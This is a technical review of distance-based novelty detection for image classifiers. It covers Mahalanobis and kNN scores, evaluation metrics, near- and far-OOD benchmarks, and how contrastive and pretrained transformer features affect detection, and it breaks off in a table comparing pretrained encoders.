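# Pretrained and self-supervised features for distance-based novelty detection

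## What is distance-based novelty detection, and why does it depend on the features?

Novelty detection is the task of deciding whether an input belongs to one of the classes in a reference dataset. Researchers call the reference data in-distribution (ID) data, and an input from outside its classes an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or outlier. Ahmadian, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Novelty Detection in Pretrained Representation Space with Locally Adapted Likelihood Ratio*, give the example of a collection of photographs of several bird species, where the detector has to pick out a bird of a species that the collection lacks. A distance-based detector turns each image into a list of numbers, its feature vector, and flags the image if the vector lies far from the vectors of the ID data.

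Novelty detection is needed because an ordinary image classifier cannot decline to make a prediction. Its last step, the softmax, spreads a total probability of one over the known classes, so a cat-or-dog classifier that receives an airplane must divide its probability between cat and dog. The split is often uneven. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its predicted class had an average probability of 91%. They call such failures silent, and worry that a medical model could return a confident wrong diagnosis when it should have passed the case to a human. The appropriate response to a novel input depends on the application. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, mention requesting human intervention, moving to a safe state, or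 making no prediction.

Any such rule needs a novelty score s(x), which should be higher for outliers, and a threshold τ. It flags x if s(x) > τ. Lowering τ catches more outliers but also rejects more legitimate inputs. The usual baseline, due to Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's highest class probability. It doesn't use distance, and a low value counts as a sign of novelty. Despite the 91% on noise, outliers tend to get lower values than ID inputs, which is enough to make MSP a serious competitor.

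### From image to distance

A distance-based detector uses an encoder, a network that maps an image to its feature vector z. The encoder is often a classifier without its last layer. The builder runs all the ID training images through the encoder and either summarises the resulting vectors or stores them all. At test time, the detector runs the new image through the same encoder, measures how far its vector lies from the ID vectors, and flags the image as novel if that distance exceeds a threshold. The builder can set the threshold without seeing any outliers, for example by choosing the value at which 95% of ID images pass. After encoding, the detector uses only z and not the image itself.

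The Mahalanobis score comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They compute the mean vector μⱼ of each known class j, and one covariance matrix S that all classes share. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean:

d(x) = minⱼ (z − μⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μⱼ)

The inverse of S divides the squared deviation in each direction by the variance in that direction. A deviation of 2 therefore adds 1 to the score where the ID classes have a variance of 4, and 16 where they have a variance of 0.25. S measures the spread of the training vectors around their own class means. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that this is a weighted average of the class covariances and differs from the covariance of the whole dataset. The formula assumes that every class is Gaussian with the same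 covariance, and later variants of the score adjust this assumption.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, drop the Gaussian assumption, having found that the feature vectors of the classes in their own model failed a statistical test of normality. They scale every vector to length one, keep all the training vectors, and score a test image by its distance to the k-th closest of them, written z₍ₖ₎:

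d(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

This is the k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score, which needs no class labels. Sun and colleagues chose k by validation, using 50 for a dataset with ten classes and 200 for one with a hundred.

### AUROC and FPR@95

Most papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly drawn outlier gets a higher novelty score than a randomly drawn ID input, with ties counting half. A random detector gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Suppose four ID images lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four outliers at 4, 5, 7 and 8. The outliers at 7 and 8 have larger distances than all four ID images, and those at 4 and 5 have larger distances than all but the ID image at 6, so 14 of the 16 pairs are ordered correctly and the AUROC is 87.5%.

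AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a working system has to use one. FPR@95 is the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID images, 95% means all four, so the threshold has to be 6. The outliers at 4 and 5 also pass, and FPR@95 is 50%. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and a poor FPR@95, and this happens with real data too. Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and used images of house numbers as outliers. Before they added refinements, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 93.9%, against 89.9% for MSP. At the threshold that passed 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted about 45% of the house numbers.

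Papers differ on which group they call positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses the definition above, the chance that an outlier is accepted as ID. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark suite, count outliers as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged when the threshold detects 95% of the outliers, and the two figures are not comparable. AUROC is the same either way, but Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that it is less informative when one group is much rarer than the other, as outliers often are in practice.

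### Near-OOD and far-OOD benchmarks

To build a test, researchers usually take one labelled dataset as ID and take outliers from other datasets that share no classes with it. The difficulty depends heavily on the pairing. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) illustrates this with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, whose hundred classes include fish, flowers, household devices and vehicles. Outliers from SVHN, a set of digits cropped from street-view photographs of house numbers, are far-OOD. Outliers from CIFAR-10 (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and so on) are near-OOD because their content resembles that of the known classes. When the paper was written, the best methods had an AUROC of about 99% on the SVHN task and only about 85% on the CIFAR-10 task.

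In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark suite, near-OOD images differ from the ID data only in their class, while far-OOD images are also a visibly different kind of picture. A detector can separate house numbers from photographs of animals using features that record almost nothing about objects. Such features can't separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, so near-OOD pairs are the better test of a representation. Researchers test the CIFAR pair with either dataset as the known data, and the two directions aren't equally hard. Every model that Fort and colleagues fine-tuned had a higher AUROC when CIFAR-10 was the known data.

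For larger experiments, the ID data are usually ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. Zhang and colleagues pair it with two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K and is used to pretrain many encoders. NINCO has 5,879 images. Because ImageNet-1K's classes are so varied, Zhang and colleagues saw no clear way to decide which outliers are close in meaning, so they sorted the datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. The "near-OOD" label on ImageNet therefore partly reflects how difficult a dataset was for detectors available in 2023. Both sets are still used, for instance in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026).

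Scores on SSB-hard call for some caution. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who count an image as an outlier only if it contains no ID object, inspected 400 random images from the set, left out the unclear ones, and found ID objects in 41.6% of the rest. On such a mixture, a detector that ranked every true outlier above every ID image and treated the contaminated images like any other ID image would make no mistakes, yet its AUROC would be only about 79% (58.4% plus half of 41.6%). To avoid this problem, they built NINCO, a dataset of 64 classes in which they checked every image themselves.

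### What no distance can recover

If a different encoder brought the ID images in the example to distances of 1, 2, 2 and 3 and left the outliers at 4, 5, 7 and 8, all 16 pairs would be in the right order. With the same detector, AUROC would rise from 87.5% to 100%, and FPR@95 would fall from 50% to zero.

Something similar happened in experiments by Sun and colleagues. They trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) and once with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls together the feature vectors of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. They then applied both distances to each encoder. The table gives FPR@95 averaged over five outlier datasets.

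| Distance | Encoder trained with cross-entropy | Encoder trained with contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 37.9% | 16.5% |
| kNN | 29.2% | 11.1% |

Changing the distance lowers the figure by 5 to 9 points, while changing the encoder lowers it by 18 to 21. The comparison is imperfect because the contrastive encoder trained for 500 passes over the data and the other for 100. But the longer training also changed the features, so the larger reduction still came from them.

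A bad encoder, by contrast, limits detection whichever distance is used. If an encoder gives outliers and ID inputs exactly the same distribution of feature vectors, any score computed from those vectors also has the same distribution for both groups. A random outlier is then as likely to score above a random ID input as below it, so the AUROC is 50%, with ties counted as half. This holds for the Mahalanobis score, the kNN score for every k, and any other function of z, however different the images look to a person.

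When the features of outliers and ID images partly overlap, the overlap limits how well any detector using those features can separate them. The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one region; it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives the AUROC of the best possible detector as 1/2 + TV − TV²/2. The paper is about telling human from machine text, but the formula applies to any two distributions. If the features of outliers and ID images have a TV of 0.2, no score computed from them can have an AUROC above 68%. An encoder cannot make the TV larger than it was between the images themselves, because each region of feature space has the same probability as the set of images that map to it. Encoders therefore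 add no information, but a good one keeps the differences that matter and arranges them so that a simple distance can detect them.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then used dogs as outliers. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance. The training task hadn't required features that separate dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped heavily.

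Li and colleagues also tried to estimate how well detection could work with the features of stronger encoders. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID images and outliers, although real detectors don't have the outliers to train on. On ImageNet against a near-OOD set, even DINOv2, a very large self-supervised model, left an error (one minus the AUROC) of more than 5%. They call that error irreducible, which is a little strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better on the same features. Their experiments also show that good features are not enough, because irrelevant differences can dominate the distance even when the features contain the relevant ones. When they used knowledge of the outliers to restrict the Mahalanobis score to the most useful directions, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average for models trained on ImageNet-1K.

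Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, use information theory to prove a related limit. If an encoder keeps only what its training task requires, and the labels that define the known classes are independent of that task, then the features carry no information about the labels and detection must fail. Real encoders meet these conditions only approximately, so the paper's experiment matters more than the proof. Yang and colleagues used a dataset of faces with seven expressions and held out a quarter of the classes as outliers. The kNN score had an AUROC of 52.0% on features from SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no labels. A classifier trained with the expression labels had 70.8% with plain MSP, which is also not good but is well above chance.

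### Where the features come from

There are three ways to obtain an encoder for a novelty detector. It can be trained from scratch on the ID data, with or without labels. It can be pretrained on a large general dataset, before the task is chosen, and then used frozen, meaning without further changes. Or it can be pretrained and then fine-tuned, meaning that training continues on the ID data.

Ahmadian and colleagues explain that training on the ID data alone is risky because the encoder is likely to become invariant to directions along which the known data hardly vary, and nobody can predict which directions will distinguish novel inputs. A model pretrained on a broad dataset has had to represent many more kinds of difference, which may include those that distinguish the novel inputs. Fine-tuning can separate the known classes more clearly, but it can also erase distinctions that those classes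 don't need.

Fort and colleagues plot all three cases for two known classes from CIFAR-100, sunflowers and turtles, with automobiles from CIFAR-10 as outliers. In the features of a small convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-100, the three groups overlap and the automobiles have low Mahalanobis distances. A frozen vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, separates the groups well after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, but the automobiles' distances hardly stand out. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, the transformer clusters the known classes and places the automobiles far from them. The plot shows only three classes in two dimensions, and the network without pretraining is also much smaller and has a different design, so we can't tell from the plot how much of the difference is due to pretraining.

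## What does self-supervised training on the known data alone achieve?

Training an encoder only on the ID images is the cleanest way to measure the benefit of better features. The encoder can't have seen outliers in pretraining data, so any gain over an ordinary classifier must come from how the encoder was trained. Self-supervised learning gives the encoder a task whose answers come from the images themselves, such as predicting how far a photograph has been rotated. Between 2019 and 2022, several groups tested whether such tasks produce better features for novelty detection than class labels do. Self-supervised tasks mostly produce better features when the outliers look nothing like the known data, but the evidence for near-OOD outliers is much more mixed.

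### What class labels leave out

A classifier needs only the features that separate its known classes, so it can discard others that would help detect outliers. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with a toy problem in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the two known classes differ only in x₁. A network trained to classify them can ignore x₂ without losing accuracy, but then an outlier with an ordinary x₁ and a very unusual x₂ gets much the same feature vector as a known input. Adding a contrastive loss, which made the features depend on both coordinates, raised the AUROC from 67% to 100%.

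The same thing can happen with photographs. *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a zebra. A network may be able to classify the zebra from its stripes alone, but it has to represent the animal's shape to tell whether the picture is upside down.

Their remedy was to train the classifier to predict rotation as well. The network receives each training image at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and an extra output predicts which rotation was applied. At test time, the novelty score combines the classifier's uncertainty about the class with the network's error in predicting the four rotations, which should be larger for unfamiliar objects. This score isn't a distance, but the experiment was an early sign that a task without class labels could teach a network something that those labels had not.

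With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the mean AUROC over eight outlier datasets rose from 91.4% for MSP to 96.2%. Most of the improvement was on far-OOD data. AUROC rose from 91.9% to 98.9% on house numbers and from 87.9% to 97.4% on textures. On CIFAR-100, the only near-OOD set of the eight, it rose from 87.2% to 90.9%, and the false-positive rate at the 95% threshold fell only from 45.9% to 44.9%.

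Hendrycks and colleagues also ran a one-class test, which later papers adopted. A single CIFAR-10 class, say horses, is the known data, and the other nine classes supply the outliers. The experimenter repeats this for all ten classes and averages the results. An ordinary classifier has nothing to learn from a single class. A network that predicted rotations and small shifts of the image reached a mean AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 58.8% for a one-class support vector machine on the raw pixels. It also beat a network trained to separate the known class from a large outside collection of images with the CIFAR pictures removed (87.3%). On 30 ImageNet classes, the same two approaches scored 85.7% and 56.1%, though the higher score took a good deal of engineering, since rotation prediction by itself reached only 65.3%.

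### One step of contrastive training

Rotation prediction has only four possible answers. A contrastive task is much harder, because the network has to recognise an individual photograph among hundreds or thousands of others. Most of the work described below uses a contrastive method called SimCLR.

A training step starts with a batch of N images. The program alters each image twice at random, by cropping it, flipping it and changing its colours, which gives 2N views. The encoder maps each view to a feature vector, a small additional network (the projection head) maps that vector to a shorter one, and the program scales the result to length one. Call it uᵢ for view i. The product uᵢ·uₖ is then the cosine similarity of two views, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. For view i, the other view of the same photograph, j, is the positive. The remaining 2N − 2 views are the negatives.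 The loss for view i is

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(uᵢ·uⱼ / T) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(uᵢ·uₖ / T) ]

where T is a constant called the temperature. The fraction is the share of the total that belongs to the positive, so the loss is low when view i is much more similar to its partner than to anything else. The program averages the loss over all 2N views, adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch.

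Suppose a batch has only two photographs, and view i has a similarity of 0.8 to its partner and of 0.6 and 0 to the two views of the other photograph. At T = 0.5 the three exponentials are 4.95, 3.32 and 1, so the partner's share of their sum is 53% and the loss is 0.63. The update pulls the partner closer and pushes the other two views away, the more similar one about 3.3 times as hard. At T = 0.1 the same similarities give the partner a share of 88% and a loss of 0.13. This leaves much less loss to reduce, even though views of two different photographs still have a similarity of 0.6.

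Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, found that lowering the training temperature made detection worse. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as outliers, AUROC fell from 89.5% at T = 0.5 to 85.5% at 0.1 and 71.6% at 0.01. Classification accuracy also fell, and they suggest that a low temperature saturates the loss before the model learns good features.

In most of their experiments the batch had 512 images, so each view had one positive and 1,022 negatives. With ten classes, roughly a hundred of those negatives belong to the same class as the view. The encoder therefore can't find the partner of a truck picture just by recognising a truck. It has to represent what distinguishes this truck from the others, which is the main reason to expect contrastive features to reveal new classes. A drawback is that the loss favours features that don't depend on exact colour, because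 a view and its recoloured partner have to match. The training uses no outside images, but it still depends on the experimenter's judgement about which differences are irrelevant.

### Contrastive training with labels

Winkens and colleagues first trained a network for 1,000 passes over the known images with the contrastive loss alone, then for another 100 or 200 passes with the contrastive and classification losses together. The second stage gathers each class into a cluster. They scored test images with a variant of the Mahalanobis score in which each class has its own covariance matrix.

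They also used label smoothing, which keeps the clusters tight by setting the correct class's target probability slightly below 1 during training. The table gives the AUROC with and without each component.

| Training | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 outliers | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 outliers | CIFAR-10 known, SVHN outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 63.9% | 81.1% | 96.7% |
| With label smoothing | 74.1% | 90.8% | 99.2% |
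| With contrastive training | 72.1% | 90.9% | 98.8% |
| With both | 78.3% | 92.9% | 99.5% |

The first column shows a rise of 14.4 points, but contrastive training can't take credit for all of it. Label smoothing, which is a one-line change to an ordinary classifier, achieves 10.2 points on its own. Once it is in place, contrastive training adds 4.2 points in the first column, 2.1 in the second and 0.3 in the third. The starting point is also weak. Plain MSP appears in the paper's own comparison at 77.1% on the hardest pair, so the complete method is only 1.2 points better than a baseline that uses no distance at all. And it needed a network three times the usual width. At the usual width the AUROC was 74.2%. (The MSP figure comes from other work with a different network, so the comparison is rough.)

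A better argument for contrastive training is that it helps with outliers that are hard to distinguish from the known classes. Winkens and colleagues graded each outlier's difficulty by training separate classifiers on the labels of the known and outlier datasets together, then measuring how much probability these classifiers gave to the known classes. For the CIFAR-100 images that the classifiers confused most with CIFAR-10, contrastive training raised the AUROC by about 18 points. The baseline had rated one photograph of a willow tree less novel than practically every CIFAR-10 test image, but the contrastively trained network rated it more novel than 75% of them. That network, which had trained on automobiles and trucks, still often rated pickup trucks and buses as perfectly normal, in some cases more so than the baseline had.

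### Detectors that use no labels

*CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) removes the labels and uses rotated copies of an image as negatives. Earlier work on SimCLR had found that using them as positives could harm the features. The method rotates every photograph in the batch by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° and treats the four results as different images, each with two random views. The features of an upright horse must then lie close to those of other crops of the same image and far from those of the same horse on its side, which serves as an artificial outlier. A further output learns to predict the rotation, much as in the earlier method.

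The basic score compares a test image x with all the training images xₘ:

s(x) = maxₘ cos(z(xₘ), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖

The score is the product of two factors, and a high value means that the image is probably known. The first factor is the cosine similarity to the nearest training image, which is a kNN score with k = 1. The second is the length of the feature vector. Tack and colleagues found that length helps, which is surprising because the contrastive loss depends only on the vectors' directions. They suggest that training lengthens the vectors of known images. The full detector computes the score for all four rotations, adds the output of the rotation classifier, and averages over random views.

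On the one-class CIFAR-10 test, plain SimCLR had a mean AUROC of 87.9%. Using rotated copies as negatives raised this to 91.6%, and adding the rotation classifier raised it to 94.3%. Using the rotated copies as positives instead gave 76.5%. Rotation prediction with shifts reached 89.8% on the same network, so the contrastive approach accounts for about 4.5 points of the 94.3%. The improvement was larger on 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100, from 79.8% to 89.6%.

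CSI detects novelty better than SimCLR, but its features are apparently no better in general. When both methods were trained on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, a linear classifier on their features reached almost the same accuracy (90.5% for SimCLR and 90.2% for CSI). Tack and colleagues conclude that a good representation for classification can differ from a good one for detection.

Rotation works because photographs of horses and ships have a right way up, which photographs of textures lack. When Tack and colleagues used a texture dataset as the known data, training with rotated negatives gave a lower AUROC than plain SimCLR, and Gaussian noise worked better. They propose choosing the transformation whose results are easiest to distinguish from the originals using plain SimCLR, which requires no outliers. The rule is sensible, but it also means that the 94.3% partly reflects a well-chosen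 assumption about the data.

With all ten CIFAR-10 classes known and CIFAR-100 as outliers, CSI reached an AUROC of 89.2% without labels, compared with 85.8% for MSP on a labelled classifier of the same design. With 30 ImageNet classes known, CSI did better when the outliers were photographs of birds (90.5% against 88.0%), but the labelled classifier did much better when they were photographs of places (90.5% against 78.3%). Tack and colleagues also found that two popular outlier datasets contained traces of faulty resizing, which made the outliers too easy to detect. After they repaired one of the datasets, CSI's AUROC on it dropped from 97.5% to 90.3%, so some far-OOD results from these years are probably too high.

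Sehwag and colleagues kept plain SimCLR and changed the score instead. They used the Mahalanobis distance to a single mean of all the known images rather than one mean per class, so neither the training nor the score needs labels. Splitting the features into several clusters made the results worse in the last layer, which was the best one for detection. Dividing by the variance was important because the directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most dominate Euclidean distance but are the least useful for recognising CIFAR-100 images.

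With CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the label-free features reached an AUROC of 90.6%, equal to that of a labelled classifier with the same training budget under the Mahalanobis score. With the datasets swapped, the label-free features reached 69.6% and the labelled ones 55.3%. The label-free features scored higher on more than half of all the dataset pairs. These comparisons understate the value of labels, because the Mahalanobis score suits that classifier badly. The same paper lists MSP, the simplest method that uses labels, at 78.0% when CIFAR-100 is known, more than eight points above the label-free detector. On ImageNet, the label-free detector was excellent on house numbers (99.1%) but worse than chance on ImageNet-O (45.2%), a set of outliers selected because they fool classifiers. The labelled features reached 75.5% on ImageNet-O.

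*CADet* (2022), a later detector built on contrastive training, complicates this last comparison. It relies on a network's ability to match transformed versions of the test image. The method did poorly on ImageNet-O when applied to a supervised network, and the paper says contrastive features handle such cases better. Whether labels help on ImageNet-O therefore seems to depend on the score as well as the features. *CADet* was about as good as existing methods at detecting ordinary new classes, and clearly better at detecting adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool a classifier.

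### Why near-OOD detection remains hard

In another experiment, Sehwag and colleagues improved the weak results with CIFAR-100 as the known data by giving the detector examples of the outliers and subtracting the distance to those examples from the distance to the known data. With the same encoder, five images per outlier class raised the AUROC from 69.6% to 78.3%, and 1,000 outliers raised it to 89.4%. This suggests that the contrastive features already contained much of the difference between the two datasets, but the distance to the known data alone didn't capture it well, as in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

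In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) investigated why by comparing three ways of training the same architecture on the known data: ordinary classification, instance discrimination (contrastive training in which only views of the same photograph are positives) and supervised contrastive training. Their instance discrimination method was MoCo, which takes its negatives from a stored queue of earlier feature vectors. The table gives the AUROC for a Mahalanobis score with a separate covariance for each class.

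| Known data and outliers | Classification | Instance discrimination | Supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 89.1% | 90.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 85.8% | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.5% | 78.4% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.1% | 61.4% | 74.6% |

Instance discrimination performs about as well as the methods that train on labels when tested on house numbers, but it scores 9 to 12 points lower than ordinary classification on the two CIFAR pairs. Keshtmand and colleagues conclude that, without fine-tuning, instance discrimination is suitable for far-OOD detection but ineffective on near-OOD data.

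Their explanation is that the loss treats photographs of two different wolves as negatives, just as it does a wolf and a bus, and so pushes the wolves apart. Nothing in the loss rewards gathering wolves into a compact region. Keshtmand and colleagues measured how far the features of each class differ from those of the whole dataset, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Summed over the classes of CIFAR-10, the divergence was 44 for instance discrimination and 194 for supervised contrastive training. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 97 and 1,604. The features from instance discrimination also varied strongly in more directions than the supervised features did.

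A house number differs from photographs of animals and vehicles in so many respects that a distance computed over many feature directions detects it. A fox is harder to detect when the known classes include dogs and cats, because it resembles them in pose, background, lighting and fur, and only a few directions set it apart. If the known classes also vary widely along those directions, the fox is no farther away than another dog would be. This explanation fits the measurements, but they are correlations, and no experiment in the study changed one property of the features while holding the rest fixed.

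The conclusion about far-OOD detection also needs qualifying. The score in the table uses class labels even where the training did not. Keshtmand and colleagues replaced it with a kernel density estimate, which ignores labels and measures how densely the known feature vectors surround a test vector. With this score, instance discrimination reached only about 57% on all four pairs, including the one with house numbers. Even with the labelled score, it reached only 40%, worse than chance, on handwritten digits when CIFAR-100 was the known data.

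"Ineffective" may be too strong for the near-OOD results, however. Sehwag and colleagues also trained without labels and reached 90.6%, compared with 78.4% for Keshtmand and colleagues. Keshtmand and colleagues used a temperature of 0.07, which is in the range where Sehwag and colleagues saw the AUROC fall, and trained for 300 passes instead of 500. They also took their features from the 128-number output on which the loss acts directly, whereas Sehwag and colleagues drop the projection head before measuring distances. Any of these choices could account for some of the gap. Both teams had poor results with CIFAR-100 as the known data, and Yang and colleagues had poor results in 2025 with SimCLR features on faces.

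Supervised contrastive training changes which pairs count as positives. If P(i) is the set of other views in the batch with the same class label as view i, the loss becomes

ℓᵢ = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ∈P(i) log [ exp(uᵢ·uₚ / T) / Σₖ≠ᵢ exp(uᵢ·uₖ / T) ]

With labels, the contrastive loss pulls the two wolves together and still pushes the bus away from both. In the table, this recovers everything that instance discrimination lost on the CIFAR pairs, but it beats ordinary classification by only 2.7 and 1.5 points. Sehwag and colleagues found a similar limit. Adding labels to the contrastive loss raised their AUROC from 90.6% to 93.4% when CIFAR-10 was known. When CIFAR-100 was known, the Mahalanobis score on the new features had an AUROC of 72.1%, still below MSP on an ordinary classifier. They reached 78.3% only by training a small classifier on the features and using its softmax probabilities instead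 of a distance.

Adding images helped more than adding labels in one test. The AUROC was 94.7% with the 5,000 training images of STL-10, another ten-class dataset, as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Adding 10,000 images from STL-10's unlabelled pool raised it to 99.4%. That pool also contains animals and vehicles from outside the ten classes, so the encoder was no longer learning from the known data alone, and some of the new images may have resembled the outliers.

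## How much did large pretrained vision transformers improve near-OOD detection?

The STL-10 result suggested that a wider range of training images might help near-OOD detection more than a cleverer training task. Pretraining widens that range much further, and in 2021 pretrained vision transformers raised AUROC on the harder direction of the CIFAR pair from about 85% to 96%. The extra data can't fully explain this gain, because convolutional networks pretrained on the same images scored well below the transformers.

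### Early results with convolutional networks

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, argued that pretraining has benefits even when it doesn't improve accuracy, including better novelty detection. They were responding to other researchers' argument that a network trained from scratch for long enough becomes just as accurate as a pretrained one. They trained a convolutional network to classify ImageNet-1K images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it for 10 passes over the known data. They trained a second network of the same design only on the known data, for 100 passes. They used MSP as the novelty score for both networks.

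With CIFAR-100 as the known data, pretraining raised the mean AUROC over eight outlier datasets from 69.4% to 83.1%. Most of the rise comes from two datasets of random noise, on which the network without pretraining was close to chance and the pretrained one scored over 96%. Without these two datasets, the mean rises only from 75.7% to 78.3%. On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD set, the AUROC fell slightly, from 75.5% to 75.3%.

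In the other direction, with CIFAR-10 known and CIFAR-100 as outliers, the AUROC rose from 87.1% to 90.7%. But in a third experiment, with 200 ImageNet classes known and photographs from ImageNet-21K as outliers, it fell slightly, from 72.7% to 71.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the 200 known classes from the pretraining data for that test. Their evidence supports pretraining much more for far-OOD than for near-OOD detection.

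### The jump from 85% to 96%

Fort and colleagues changed both the architecture and the pretraining data. They started from a public vision transformer (ViT) pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K.

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares. At 224 × 224 pixels, with squares of 16 × 16, there are 196 of them. The network turns each square into a vector, called a token, adds information about its position, and puts one extra token, the class token, at the front. Each layer then updates every token using all the others, an operation called self-attention. It computes three vectors from each token (a query, a key and a value), stacks them as the rows of the matrices Q, K and V, and outputs

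softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. Each token therefore receives a weighted average of all the values, with the largest weights on tokens whose keys best match its query. After the last layer, the class token serves as the feature vector z, which has 768 numbers in the base-size model, ViT-B. A convolutional network works more locally, and its early layers combine only neighbouring pixels.

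Fort and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the known classes and scored test images with the Mahalanobis distance. They found that fine-tuning without the usual random cropping and flipping produced better features. Their best version was a hybrid in which a convolutional network processes the image before the transformer. The table gives the hybrid's results. FPR is the share of known images wrongly flagged, as in OpenOOD v1.5.

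| Known data and outliers | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP | FPR, Mahalanobis | FPR, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% | 92.1% | 18.7% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 98.5% | 97.8% | 6.9% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 97.8% | 97.2% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Places365 | 94.0% | 88.4% | 29.2% | 51.0% |

In the first row, MSP on the new network scores 7 points above the earlier 85% without using any distance, and switching to the Mahalanobis score adds another 4 points. MSP scored 77% or 78% on this pair with the networks discussed in the previous section, so better features account for most of the improvement. A detector with an AUROC of 96.2% still raises a false alarm on nearly one in five known images if it has to catch 95% of the outliers.

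On house numbers, the transformer didn't beat the 99% that earlier methods had reached. Its near-OOD result was almost as high as its far-OOD result. The lowest AUROC in the table is for Places365, a collection of scene photographs. CIFAR-100 has classes such as road, forest and mountain, so some of the images counted as outliers probably show known classes. The CIFAR results could be too high, since ImageNet-21K includes many of the animals and vehicles in both CIFAR datasets.

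To put the 96% in perspective, Fort and colleagues tried the task themselves. They went through 3,780 images, 20 at a time, and clicked on those that belonged to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Their AUROC was also about 96%. This doesn't show that the transformer had reached human level, because the two figures are only loosely comparable. Picking out CIFAR-10 images corresponds to treating CIFAR-10 as the known data, and the transformer scored 98.5% in that direction. They also gave only yes-or-no answers. The AUROC of such answers is the average of the share of CIFAR-10 images selected and the share of CIFAR-100 images left unselected. The detector can raise its AUROC by giving less confident scores to the images it gets wrong, which the people in this test couldn't do. Fort and colleagues present their figure as a rough estimate and don't claim it is the best that people can do.

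Some of the remaining errors come from mistakes in the datasets. The CIFAR-10 images that the detector placed closest to CIFAR-100 included a fox labelled "cat" and a kangaroo labelled "deer". CIFAR-100 has classes for both animals, so it was correct to treat these images as known. Others were automobiles and trucks that lay near buses and streetcars. CIFAR-10's automobile class and CIFAR-100's bus class both contain many vans, so no detector could sort such images reliably, and a perfect score on this pair would be suspicious.

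### How much is due to the architecture?

Fort and colleagues fine-tuned several other networks that were also pretrained on ImageNet-21K. BiT is a family of convolutional networks, tested in a small and a large version. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into squares, as a vision transformer does, but mixes information between them with fully connected layers instead of attention. The table gives results with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers.

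| Encoder | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R50x1 (small) | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| BiT R101x3 (large) | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| ViT-B | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |

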